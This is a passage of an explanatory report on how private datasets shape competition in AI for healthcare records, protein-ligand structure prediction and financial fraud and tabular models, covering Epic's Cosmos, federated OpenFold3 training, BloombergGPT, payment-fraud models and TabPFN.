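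England has records with much wider coverage. Researchers at University College London and King's College London began training a national version of the Foresight model on de-identified National Health Service (NHS) data from about 57 million people. Waxler and colleagues describe an earlier version that combined coded records with medical concepts extracted from doctors' notes. NHS England paused the national project in June 2025, after doctors' organisations objected that general practices had supplied the records for covid-19 research and had not known they were being used to train an AI model. The researchers were still testing the model, so there was no accuracy figure to compare with Comet's.

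Some outsiders have assembled large collections by other routes. Waxler and colleagues list Med-BERT, trained on data from 28 million patients, and MOTOR, trained on 55 million patient records. Investors still see room for newcomers. Pennic (2026) reports in *Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab* that a new laboratory called Ortet launched in September 2026 with a $500 million commitment to build health models. Ortet could spend that money on records and computing power, but the current rules don't let it buy access to Cosmos.

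### What the law opens

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 forbids information blocking, which means unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health information or with its exchange or use. The ban applies to hospitals, exchange networks and developers of certified record software. A developer that breaks it can be fined up to $1 million per violation and, according to a headline in Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*, may lose its certification.

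These rules help patients' records move with them between hospitals. If the diabetic woman changes hospitals, Epic can't refuse to pass on her history just because the new hospital uses a competitor's software. But the rules cover only identifiable records, which recipients need a lawful purpose to obtain, and not de-identified collections. A start-up can use the rules to help a hospital get its own patients' records out of Epic's software, but not to demand a copy of Cosmos.

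The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, goes further. Under the timetable in the adopted text, most categories of health data become available for research and other secondary uses in March 2029, and the rest, including genetic data, in March 2031. Companies and universities will apply to a national body for a permit, which can cover training AI. Hospitals and other holders must then supply the data, usually for a fee.

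Applicants will work with the data inside a secure computing environment and may take out only anonymous results. Patients can opt out, and data holders can ask for protection of their trade secrets. The regulation could give European outsiders access to something like Cosmos without requiring membership, but its usefulness will depend on how well records from different countries can be combined. Regulators will also have to decide when a trained model counts as anonymous, since models can memorise unusual records.

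### Privacy and commercial advantage

Particle Health, an American start-up, retrieves patients' records for other companies through Carequality, a national exchange network. Both Particle and Epic offer software that helps health insurers obtain records.

In March 2024 Epic complained to Carequality that some of Particle's customers were requesting records for treatment when they were not treating the patients. The next month Epic cut off some of those customers. Particle sued in September 2024, accusing Epic of using its strength in hospital software to monopolise the market for insurers' tools. Particle said that connecting a new customer used to take less than two days but now took more than a month in some cases, Healthcare Dive reports.

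Carequality's findings supported part of Epic's complaint. Carequality suspended two of Particle's customers for 12 months for falsely claiming a treatment purpose, and put Particle under extra supervision for six months. In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald called this plan "entirely reasonable" and dismissed five of Particle's nine claims. She let Particle pursue its claims of monopolisation, attempted monopolisation and monopoly leveraging (using power in one market to gain it in another), according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025). She also let it pursue a claim that Epic had interfered with its contracts.

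Buchwald limited the first round of evidence gathering to whether insurers' tools form a separate market. If they don't, the monopoly claims could fail. Epic planned to seek an early judgment on that point, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit*. It has since denied all the remaining claims. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic denies all claims in Particle Health antitrust lawsuit* quotes Particle's chief executive, who calls patient privacy "a pretext, not a true motivation". The 2025 ruling found only that the surviving claims were plausible enough to proceed, and a win for Particle would not by itself give anyone access to Cosmos.

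Texas filed a broader antitrust suit in December 2025, accusing Epic of using its control of records to harm competitors and keep key data from hospitals and patients (Bloomberg Law, *Texas Files Antitrust Suit Against Epic Systems Over Health Data*, 2025). Epic has also sued companies that it accuses of misusing records. In June 2026, it dropped its claims against one of them, SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. SelfRx said it did not know who had taken them (Olsen, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*, 2026).

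A company that holds health records can restrict access both to protect patients and to protect its business, so the better test is whether a restriction fits the privacy risk. Suspending a company that lied about treating patients protects those patients, whoever gains commercially. Delaying access for a competitor's honest customers would be harder to justify on privacy grounds. Privacy also explains why Epic doesn't let the public download Cosmos, since a long sequence of dated events may identify a person even without a name. It doesn't explain why a vetted university without an Epic hospital can't analyse the data in a secure environment, when researchers at hundreds of health systems can. The membership rule may be a fair way to reward contributors, but it excludes non-contributors however well they protect patients' privacy.

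### Where size stops helping

Cosmos is large enough to include many patients with rare conditions, such as sickle cell disease, that a single hospital might see only a few times a year. Its American patients also resemble the national population fairly closely, whereas UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better off than average.

Adding more records does not correct an error that all of them share. Cosmos often misses care at hospitals outside the network and may never record deaths at home. A diagnosis code may reflect what a doctor suspected or what an insurer would pay for. Waxler and colleagues cite research that found a lower rate of lupus than expected using diagnosis codes in Cosmos. A model trained on more of these codes will predict the codes better but still have the same undercount, so on the learning curve, the error from faulty labels does not shrink as D grows.

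In a well-known 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors found such bias in a different commercial program, which predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. The program gave Black patients the same risk scores as considerably healthier white patients, because the health system had spent less on Black patients. With more billing records, it would have reproduced that pattern more precisely. Waxler and colleagues did not test whether Comet's accuracy differs between groups of patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues broke down results for children by age but say that differences between other groups may remain hidden.

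Accuracy can also fall when a model moves to another hospital, where doctors order different tests and use codes differently. Epic trained an earlier product, which warned of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), on about 405,000 encounters at three health systems. Andrew Wong and co-authors tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021 and measured an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The product missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, but raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

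Training on 310 health systems should make Curiosity less dependent on the practices of any few of them. But the researchers split the training and test data by patient, so both sets came from the same health systems. The test therefore can't show how well the model would perform at a hospital outside those systems. Such a hospital would have to test the model on its own patients' records, which it could also use to test or adjust an outside developer's model.

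## Protein structures: a public archive and drug companies' private ones

Epic's records were private from the start, but since 1971 laboratories have deposited the protein structures they measure, mostly with public money, in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which anyone may download. Future Medicine's *How Open Data Is Fueling the AI Drug Discovery Era* calls it the first open-access digital data resource in biology. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, on PDB structures. Drug companies hold thousands more structures that they have never published, many of which show how proteins bind to possible drugs.

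### What a structure record contains

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. For example, CDK2, a protein that helps control cell division, begins MENFQKVEKIGEGTYGV. A structure record adds the positions of the atoms, which researchers often work out from how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays. If the crystal also contained a ligand (a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to the protein), the record includes the positions of the ligand's atoms too. A typical entry in Polaris' *Runs N' Poses Dataset* holds the protein's sequence and three-dimensional shape, a diagram of the ligand's chemical bonds, and the ligand's pose, meaning where it sits and which way it faces.

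Protein sequences are far more plentiful than structures. The research organisation Biohub (2026) trained its open model ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences, more than 10,000 times the number of structures in the PDB. Sequences also contain clues about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, and a model can find such pairs by comparing versions of the protein from thousands of species.

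AlphaFold still needed measured structures to learn how to turn these clues into positions. There are no such clues for a drug a chemist made last year, because no protein evolved to fit it. The sequence of CDK2 is also the same whether or not a drug is attached.

### From the archive to open models

According to STAT's *AbbVie, J&J to add proprietary data to AI protein model*, about 200,000 public structures were enough to train AlphaFold because amino acids combine in a limited number of ways, and the Protein Data Bank (PDB) covered enough of them. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European research institute, now offer more than 260 million predicted structures for free in the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*.

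Academic groups then reproduced much of the system. In 2021 Mohammed AlQuraishi, now a professor at Columbia University, co-founded OpenFold, which releases its models, code and training data. The computing cost millions of dollars, and drug companies helped pay because they did not want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. In return they get early access and a say in what OpenFold works on.

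OpenFold3 reproduces AlphaFold3, the 2024 version of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of a protein and its ligand together (co-folding). Other open co-folding models include Boltz-2, Chai-1 and Protenix. Seven published models are similar enough to AlphaFold3 in design that one program can run them all (Hugging Face, *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*). Hua, Ma and colleagues add another open model in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), and thank the AlphaFold, Protenix and OpenFold teams for code and, in some cases, training data. A newcomer with enough computing power can therefore get both the method and the public data.

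### Where public data run short

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, so a chemist who wants to improve a drug needs to know how it sits in that pocket. Of the more than 240,000 structures in the public Protein Data Bank (PDB), only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris is a Berlin company that helps drug firms train models on private data, so it has an interest in pointing out the limits of public data.

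On a common test called PoseBusters, AlphaFold3 nevertheless places more than 75% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured pose. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The distance is a root-mean-square deviation:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the distances between the predicted and measured positions of the ligand's n atoms. If 18 of a drug's 20 atoms are 0.5 Å off and the other two are 6 Å off, the RMSD is 1.96 Å and the prediction passes, even though one end of the drug is in the wrong place. Researchers therefore often add a second measure, LDDT-PLI, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model reproduces the distances between the ligand's atoms and nearby protein atoms.

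*Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt, Durairaj and Schwede, 2025) tested AlphaFold3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on 2,600 structures that the PDB had released after the models' training data ended. The study, known as "Runs N' Poses", sorted the structures by how closely the ligand and its pocket resembled anything in the training data. A prediction counted as successful if its RMSD was below 2 Å and its LDDT-PLI was above 0.8 (Polaris, *Runs N' Poses*).

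Apheris reports that among structures with fewer than 100 similar examples in the training data, the success rate fell almost linearly as coverage declined, to about 20% in the group with the least coverage. According to a review of the study on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, accuracy fell even when the ligand's position differed only slightly from that of one in the training data. Škrinjar and co-authors concluded that the models largely memorise poses. Blopig's *Pose Prediction* reports that on PoseBusters, too, models do better on proteins that resemble their training data.

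However, the models can do more than memorise. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested them on more than 500 ligands for one pocket of a coronavirus protein, and they predicted poses better than a conventional docking program, which searches for the best physical fit. The study's reviewers were satisfied that similarity between ligands did not explain the result, but noted that the models missed rare changes in the protein's shape. The pocket was familiar, so the test shows that the models can predict how a new ligand binds in a known pocket, which is easier than predicting how one binds in a new pocket.

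### Why drug companies have the missing structures

When a company develops a drug, its chemists may make hundreds of variants and determine the structures of some of them bound to the target protein. They use each structure to decide what to change next. A competitor who saw the structures could learn which protein the company is working on and which molecules look promising, possibly before the company has patented them. According to Apheris, AlQuraishi says such data exist in large quantities but companies can't readily share them because of intellectual property. John Karanicolas, head of computational drug discovery at AbbVie, told *Nature* that his company's internal data are exactly what the PDB lacks, as quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*.

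No single drug company has enough private protein structures to cover the field. Competitors could all gain from training on one another's structures if none had to reveal its own.

### Training without moving the structures

The AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, which Apheris runs, has nine drug companies as members. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started its first project, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025). Working with AlQuraishi's laboratory, the five companies further trained the public OpenFold3 model on 20,167 private structures.

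The companies used federated training, which let them train a shared model without sharing their data. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how it worked. A central server sent each company the same model. Each company adjusted the model ten times inside its own computing environment, using eight batches of structures for each adjustment, and returned an update of about 2 gigabytes. The server combined the five updates into a new model and sent it out to begin the next round.

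In the simplest method, federated averaging, the server takes the mean of the changes:

new value = old value + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ + Δ₅) / 5

Suppose one of the model's parameters is 0.40, and training at the five companies changes it by +0.02, +0.01, 0, +0.04 and −0.02. The mean change is +0.01, so the new value is 0.41. The server does the same for every parameter and never receives a structure. Apheris also tested a method called DiLoCo, which lets the companies exchange updates less often.

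Each round had to wait for the slowest company. If one company takes 24 seconds longer than the rest in each round, that adds 40 minutes over 100 rounds. The companies also had to agree on file formats, quality thresholds and a way to separate training structures from test structures without showing each other the structures. Without that separation, one company's training data might include a near-copy of another's test case, and the model would look better than it was.

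Training took almost a month on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $170,000. A small start-up could afford that, but it could not buy the structures.

### What the companies gained

The companies tested the model on 1,056 private structures that they had kept out of training. The figures for the public OpenFold3 and the federated version come from *AlphaFold is running out of data*, and the averages come from *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*, both by Apheris. The third row is an estimate based on the reported lead of 10 or 11 percentage points.

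| Model | Accurate contacts between protein and ligand | Correct poses |
|---|---|---|
| Public OpenFold3 | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Best public score | About 41% | About 36% |
| Federated OpenFold3 | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The best public model got little more than a third of the poses right on these structures, whereas AlphaFold3 gets three-quarters right on PoseBusters. The tests differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that public benchmarks overstate the models' accuracy.

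The first and last rows are good evidence for the value of private data, because the two models have the same design and the last model began as a copy of the first. The failure rate on poses fell by a quarter, from 71.1% to 53.2%. Apheris says the private structures roughly tripled the drug-related data available for training. If failures follow the learning curve with no irreducible error, these figures imply an exponent b of about 0.26, a little below the 0.3 used in earlier examples.

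That exponent probably overstates how much more data would help a company outside the group. The test structures came from the same five companies as the new training data, and presumably often from similar research programmes. Runs N' Poses showed that models do best on cases that resemble their training data. The federated model also beat every version trained on one company's structures alone. That comparison matters most to a company deciding whether to join, but Apheris's summary doesn't give the margin.

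### Isomorphic's private model and the open ones

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, keeps its newest models private. In February 2026 it announced that its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold3 on a hard test of protein-ligand structures. The company also reports that IsoDDE predicts how tightly a drug binds better than Boltz-2 and slower physics-based methods do. AlQuraishi told Scientific American that he was especially impressed by IsoDDE's results on molecules very different from its training data, and that Isomorphic must have done "something pretty novel".

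If he is right, a better method can make up for some of the missing structures, as RankEmbed did for missing clicks. But Isomorphic has not disclosed the method, so outsiders can't copy it or check how much of the gain came from data. Isomorphic and the AISB companies also used different tests, so their results don't show which model is better.

Open models are still improving. OpenFold released the training data, weights and code for a new version of OpenFold3 in March 2026, but acknowledged that predicting how antibodies bind to their targets remained difficult (Business Wire). AlphaFold3 still did better on Runs N' Poses, particularly on unfamiliar cases, according to Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*. OpenFold3 often generated a good pose but failed to rank it first, which better methods might fix without new structures. In May Biohub released ESMFold2, which companies may use without restriction.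 In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026), a researcher called its predictions of how proteins bind to each other impressive, though Isomorphic and developers of other open models had already made large gains on that problem.

### Leaks and free-riding

Federated training keeps the structures inside each company, but the finished model still contains information learned from them. A member that suspects a competitor is working on a certain protein with a certain type of molecule could enter both into the shared model. If the model gives the pose an unusually high confidence score, although the PDB contains nothing similar, another member may well have such a structure. Security researchers call this membership inference. The attack works better the more a model memorises, so the findings of Škrinjar and co-authors are a reason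 to take it seriously.

The attack has limits. The attacker needs a good initial guess, the answer doesn't identify the company, and co-folding models are sometimes confident about poses that are physically impossible. Apheris says its own simulated attacks confirmed that the trained models do not leak sensitive information or let anyone reconstruct the data. Each company's security staff also approved the software before installing it. But Apheris sells this service, so a failed attack by an independent team would be more convincing.

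A member could also hold back its best structures and still receive the shared model. With the exponent estimated above, withholding 2,000 of the 20,167 structures would raise the share of inaccurate contacts from 47.9% to about 49%. The member could then train its own copy on the withheld structures and lose almost nothing. The other members can't inspect its files, so they have to rely on the contract, the agreed quality thresholds and the prospect of further projects together. There is no sign that any of the five members held back structures in this way.

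Only participants receive the private model, so companies that contribute nothing can't free-ride on it as they can on OpenFold's models, which are open to everyone. The two projects deliberately divide the work. OpenFold builds the public model and AISB adds private data, as they explained when Apheris joined OpenFold (Business Wire). AISB's members thus build their model on decades of public deposits without having to publish it.

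### Who is left outside

The network lowers the barrier considerably for its members. A company with 4,000 structures gets a model trained on 20,000, without buying its rivals or waiting for them to publish. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have begun a second project, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly drugs bind. It will also use the companies' measurements of binding strength and large-scale screening results.

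For everyone else, the barrier is now higher, because the companies they compete with have a better model. The participants own its weights, and in 2025 there were no plans to let anyone else use it. As with Epic's Cosmos, outsiders can join by contributing data, but a start-up with no past drug programmes has little to contribute. University groups have produced many of the structures that all these models depend on, but they have already made them public, so they have nothing exclusive to offer in return for membership.

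An outsider working on a single protein may not need the federated model. Apheris offers software for testing open models such as OpenFold3 on a company's own structures and training them further where they are not accurate enough. A start-up could pay a laboratory to measure some structures of its target and train an open model on them. The federated model should help more at the start of a project, before any structures of the target exist, or when a company wants to compare many targets.

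Public laboratories can also add to the archive. OpenBind, an initiative that the UK government announced in 2025, is producing new structures of proteins with ligands and using them to train OpenFold3 (Business Wire). The initiative's first model, OpenBind-0, came out in August 2026 with 717 new structures for testing co-folding models (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). The five companies used about 28 times as many structures, and they can download the new ones too.

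## Finance: Bloomberg's archive, payment records and synthetic tables

Drug companies improved a public model by adding their private protein structures. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg also used private data, training a language model on its own text archive as well as public data, but a general model outscored it on most tests that same year. Payment companies have done better with their transaction records. Researchers in Germany built a leading model for tables that was trained only on synthetic ones.

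### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg sells news, prices and analysis to banks and traders through a subscription service called the Terminal. Its model, BloombergGPT, has 50 billion parameters. According to *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023), the company assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text from its archive and 345 billion from public collections, and trained the model on 569 billion of the combined tokens.

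Most of the archive was not exclusive to Bloomberg. About 298 billion of its tokens came from websites with financial content, and another 14 billion came from company filings, most of which anyone can read in a US regulator's database. Bloomberg's own journalists and analysts wrote only 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of the combined collection. An outsider could have obtained much of the rest, but would have had to find and clean it and pay for some of the news.

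OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg described its model. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models on public tests. The scores below, out of 100, are accuracy for the questions about accounts and F1 for the other tests. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the right answers and gives few wrong ones.

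| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news (PhraseBank) | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment of news and microblogs (FiQA) | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Linked questions about company accounts (ConvFinQA) | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

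The comparison is imperfect. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, and some of the test data differed. For example, their test on headlines had six categories instead of nine. GPT-4 may also have been trained on some of these public tests. But such differences can hardly explain a 33-point gap on the questions about accounts.

Bloomberg's archive seems to have helped. BloombergGPT scored 75.1 on FiQA, while three older general models scored 53.1 or less. On the questions about accounts, it beat a general model with 176 billion parameters by seven points. But general models were improving so fast that GPT-4 did better without the archive. Li and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-4 was larger and better at numerical reasoning. General models also learn from plenty of web text similar to the news, filings and social media posts used in the tests.

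GPT-4 did worse at finding the names of people, places and organisations. Li and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback, which makes a model better at answering questions, does little for this kind of labelling. Bloomberg's archive doesn't explain the result, because GPT-NeoX, an older general model less than half the size of BloombergGPT, scored 61.0 without it. The best score, higher than BloombergGPT's, came from a much simpler statistical model trained on five annotated agreements similar to the test documents. The same type of model scored only 17.2 after training on general text.

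Bloomberg has not released the model. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training it cost $2.67 million, and warns that such a model soon goes out of date and is expensive to retrain. Bloomberg has since added generative AI to the Terminal, starting with summaries of companies' earnings calls in January 2024. Any model that writes these summaries needs the transcripts of the calls.

### From a card payment to model input

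Suppose somebody pays €23.40 in a Lisbon restaurant at 8:15 on a Friday evening. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the banking app Revolut prepares such a record for its model, also called PRAGMA. Each piece of information has a key, which identifies the field, and a value.

| Part of the record | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Type: card payment | One token for "type" and one for "card payment" |
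| Amount: €23.40 | One token for "amount" and one for the range the amount falls in |
| Merchant category: restaurant | One token for "merchant category" and one for "restaurant" |
| Description on the statement | The key, repeated for each word fragment |
| Time | The hour, the day of the week and the day of the month |

The model also needs to know how long before the customer's latest event the payment took place. If the gap is t seconds, the model receives

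8 × ln(1 + t/8)

Ten seconds becomes 6.5, an hour becomes 49 and a day becomes 74. This scale preserves differences of a few seconds between recent events without giving old events enormous values.

Revolut's training set contained 24 billion events from 26 million customer records, including card payments, transfers, messages and app use. The model first learned to fill in hidden tokens from the rest of a customer's history, so nobody had to label the events. Revolut then trained it further on cases with known outcomes, such as payments that had turned out to be fraudulent.

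### Why fraud patterns are not on the web

Criminals who buy stolen card numbers often try them to see which still work, a practice called card testing. Web articles describe card testing in general terms, but training a fraud-detection model requires records of the amount, timing, device and outcome of actual attempts. Payment companies keep these records confidential to protect their customers and to avoid showing criminals how to escape detection.

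Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, give an example from the payment company Ant International. After Ant's system rejected a payment, the person tried another card from the same device and internet address and was rejected again. A third attempt, with a new card and device but the same internet address, succeeded two minutes after the first. A bank that issued one of the cards would have seen only one of these attempts and, however many customers it has, would lack the variable that links them.

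Revolut's model has a similar weakness. It processes each customer's history separately, and it scored 47.1% lower at detecting money laundering than Revolut's existing system, which uses connections between customers.

Payment companies also have to work out which records show fraud. According to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, Stripe labels card tests that succeeded and combines them with manual reviews and information about new attacks. It retrains its models often because criminals keep changing their methods. Old fraud records therefore lose value, and a company needs a steady flow of payments to replace them.

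An outsider can train on simulated payments. IBM has published a synthetic dataset of 24 million card transactions, and Ant's researchers tested their design on it. The 0.5% of payments that the model rated riskiest contained 83% of the fraud in that dataset, compared with 30% in Ant's real payments. The two datasets differ in other ways, but simulated criminals use only the methods their programmers thought of, and they don't change those methods after a rejection.

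### What the payment companies report

Stripe announced its payments model, trained on tens of billions of transactions, in 2025. Its head of applied machine learning told The Stack that the company had not known whether methods from language models would work on payments. *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, gives the best-known result, a rise in the detection rate for card testing from 59% to 97%. That is a relative increase of 64%, which matches the improvement Stripe claimed for attacks on large businesses.

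The baseline was Stripe's previous models, which had already reduced card testing by 80% over two years. If the figures are right, the share of attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%. But Stripe did not say how many legitimate payments the new model flagged by mistake, and a system that blocked every payment would detect 100% of attacks. Flinter (2026), in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model*, writes that current systems often mistakenly flag rare, expensive purchases such as a wedding ring, and that Mastercard's new model recognises them better, though Mastercard gives no figures.

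In *TREASURE* (2025), Yeh, Saini and colleagues report results for Visa. The table compares the claims of four companies, all of which tested their own models.

| Company | Training data | Claimed result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe (2025) | Tens of billions of transactions | Card-testing detection up from 59% to 97% | Its previous models |
| Visa (2025) | About 6 billion transactions | 111% better at detecting abnormal behaviour | Its deployed system, on past data and an undisclosed measure |
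| Revolut (2026) | 24 billion events | 64.7% more fraud caught, with 16.7% higher precision | Its own fraud model, with no absolute figures |
| Ant (2026) | Mainly its own payment data, amount undisclosed | Losses 37.88% lower | A decision-tree system, in a live trial |

Relative figures are hard to interpret without the starting point. If Revolut's old model caught 30% of fraud, the new one would catch 49%, but if the old one caught 60%, the new one would catch 99%.

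Ant's evidence is the strongest because Ant assigned live payments at random to the new model, the decision-tree system and a neural network it already used. For eight weeks, the three systems scored card payments without acting on them. For the next ten, each system could intervene in the riskiest 0.5% of its payments. During those ten weeks, the new model's rate of chargebacks (payments reversed after the cardholder disputes them) was 26% lower than the decision trees' rate, after an adjustment for dates, and about 16% lower than the neural network's.

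These results mostly show that a new kind of model makes better use of a company's data than the old kind did, not how far behind an outsider with less data would be. Visa came closer to testing this by training its model on records from different numbers of cardholders. Performance kept improving as the number grew, although Yeh and colleagues do not disclose the scores. Visa handles more than 300 billion transactions a year, and even the largest training set held only about a week's worth.

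Ant also tested whether data from one business help in another. Its researchers left one business's payment histories out of the general training, then trained the model further on that business's confirmed cases. The model scored 34.5% better on Ant's internal measure than a model of the same design without the general training.

In another test, they trained models for a group of merchants with only a tenth of the available fraud labels. The 0.5% of payments that a model without general training rated riskiest contained 4.7% of the fraud. General training on the group's own histories raised this to 6.1%, and training on a different merchant's histories raised it to 8.7%. The other merchant's histories were longer, averaging 29.5 events rather than 7.8. With a quarter of the labels, the group's own histories were more useful than the other merchant's, and a mixture of the two worked best.

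An outsider could in principle use histories from another market in the same way. But companies that already process payments hold most of the long histories, so the finding mainly helps them expand, as in the domino effect that Prüfer and Schottmüller describe.

### How TabPFN learns from invented tables

Many companies have a smaller problem than Visa's. A regional lender might want to predict whether new applicants will repay, using a spreadsheet of 5,000 past loans with columns for income, debt and whether the borrower repaid. For about 20 years, the best tools for such tables were gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules. A developer has to train a new set of trees for every table.

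Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced an alternative called TabPFN in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained it on around 100 million synthetic tables and no real ones. A program creates each table in five steps.

1. It chooses the table's size and difficulty at random.
2. It draws a random graph of causes and effects, in which arrows run from some quantities to others and never form a loop.
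3. For each row, it puts random numbers into the quantities that have no causes and calculates the others from them.
4. It picks some of the quantities as the table's columns and one as the target to predict.
5. It makes the table messier, for instance by distorting values or deleting some.

The calculation in the third step has the form

z_i = f_i(causes of z_i, ε_i)

where z_i is one of the quantities, f_i is a randomly chosen function and ε_i is random noise. The function may be a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts numbers into categories.

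For example, the program might draw a number A, set B to A² plus a little noise, and set C to "yes" if B is above 2. It keeps A as a column and C as the target, and leaves out B. One row has A = −1.6 and "yes", another has 0.3 and "no", and a third has 1.5 and "yes". To predict C in further rows, the model has to infer that the answer depends on how far A is from zero. Because the numbers don't stand for anything, the model learns how to find patterns in tables but nothing about loans or patients.

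During training, the program hides the target in some rows, and the model predicts it from the other rows. Hollmann and colleagues trained the model once, over two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, which a university group can afford.

To use TabPFN, the lender gives it the 5,000 past loans and the new applications together. The model compares each cell with the others in its row and with the same column in other rows, then estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. Its parameters do not change. A language model does something similar when it picks up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In mathematical terms, TabPFN approximates

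p(y | x, T) = Σ p(y | x, m) × p(m | T)

Here T is the table of past loans, x is a new application and y is its outcome. The sum runs over all the processes m that could have generated the table and gives more weight to those that fit the table better. The program that makes the synthetic tables determines which processes the model considers.

### Results, size limits and real tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the 29 where the task was to sort rows into categories, it took 2.8 seconds on average and beat the best earlier methods even when those had been tuned for four hours. On a scale where the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, a leading decision-tree program, averaged 0.752, both on default settings. This scale exaggerates small differences in accuracy. More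 practically, TabPFN did as well with half the rows as the next best method did with all of them.

The 2025 version was slow, however. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns of past data, one prediction took 0.2 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as with CatBoost. Ant has 0.25 seconds to decide on a card payment, including the time it takes to look up the customer's history.

Later versions have raised the size limits. Prior Labs, a company with ties to TabPFN's developers, recommends version 2.5 for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and says a newer model can handle 10 million rows. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) names versions 3 and 3.5 as the latest. The blog Macinchem (2026) quotes Prior Labs' report that version 3 beats all other models, including those tuned for each dataset, on the standard benchmark TabArena. Outsiders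 can download version 2.5, but only for non-commercial use.

The advantage may not hold in every field. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods did equally well on medical records. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that real borrowers may differ from anything in the synthetic tables. For example, lenders tend to lose either very little or nearly everything when a borrower defaults, and a model could misjudge the losses if this pattern was rare in its training tables.

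Some developers therefore train on real tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites one such model, TabDPT, which is competitive with those trained on synthetic data. It also cites a study in which further training on real tables improved an earlier version of TabPFN. The business software company SAP trained its ConTextTab model (2025) on real tables so that the model could use the words in them, such as column names. ConTextTab was competitive overall and did especially well on tables with a lot of text. But SAP took the training tables from public sources, not from its customers' accounts, so the result doesn't show what private business tables would add.

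TabPFN is good evidence for the argument that synthetic data weaken incumbents, because its makers needed only general mathematical knowledge of how columns can depend on one another. They could not have invented Ant's fraud records this way, because nobody outside a payment company knows in enough detail how criminals currently behave.

### Training data and data at the time of use

TabPFN's developers needed no private data, but a lender needs its own loan records to use the model. Frank Hutter, one of the developers, said in a University of Freiburg statement that TabPFN suits small companies because it needs few resources and little data. But a new lender with no past loans has no examples to give the model, so it can't use it to predict which applicants will repay. Private data therefore don't keep new developers out of this market, but they can still put new lenders at a disadvantage.

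A company that holds data can shut out competing AI developers if they need the data for training. If a model needs the data only when a customer uses the model, any developer can compete, as long as the customer has the data and is allowed to share it. Bloomberg is in a stronger position with current prices, which are needed at that later stage, than with its training archive. A general model can learn financial language from the web, but it needs a supply of current prices to show a trader how a bond's price moved this morning. Bloomberg can charge for those prices whichever model uses them, and can stop supplying a customer who doesn't pay. If it sold a copy of its archive for training, it could not easily have what the buyer's model learned from it removed.

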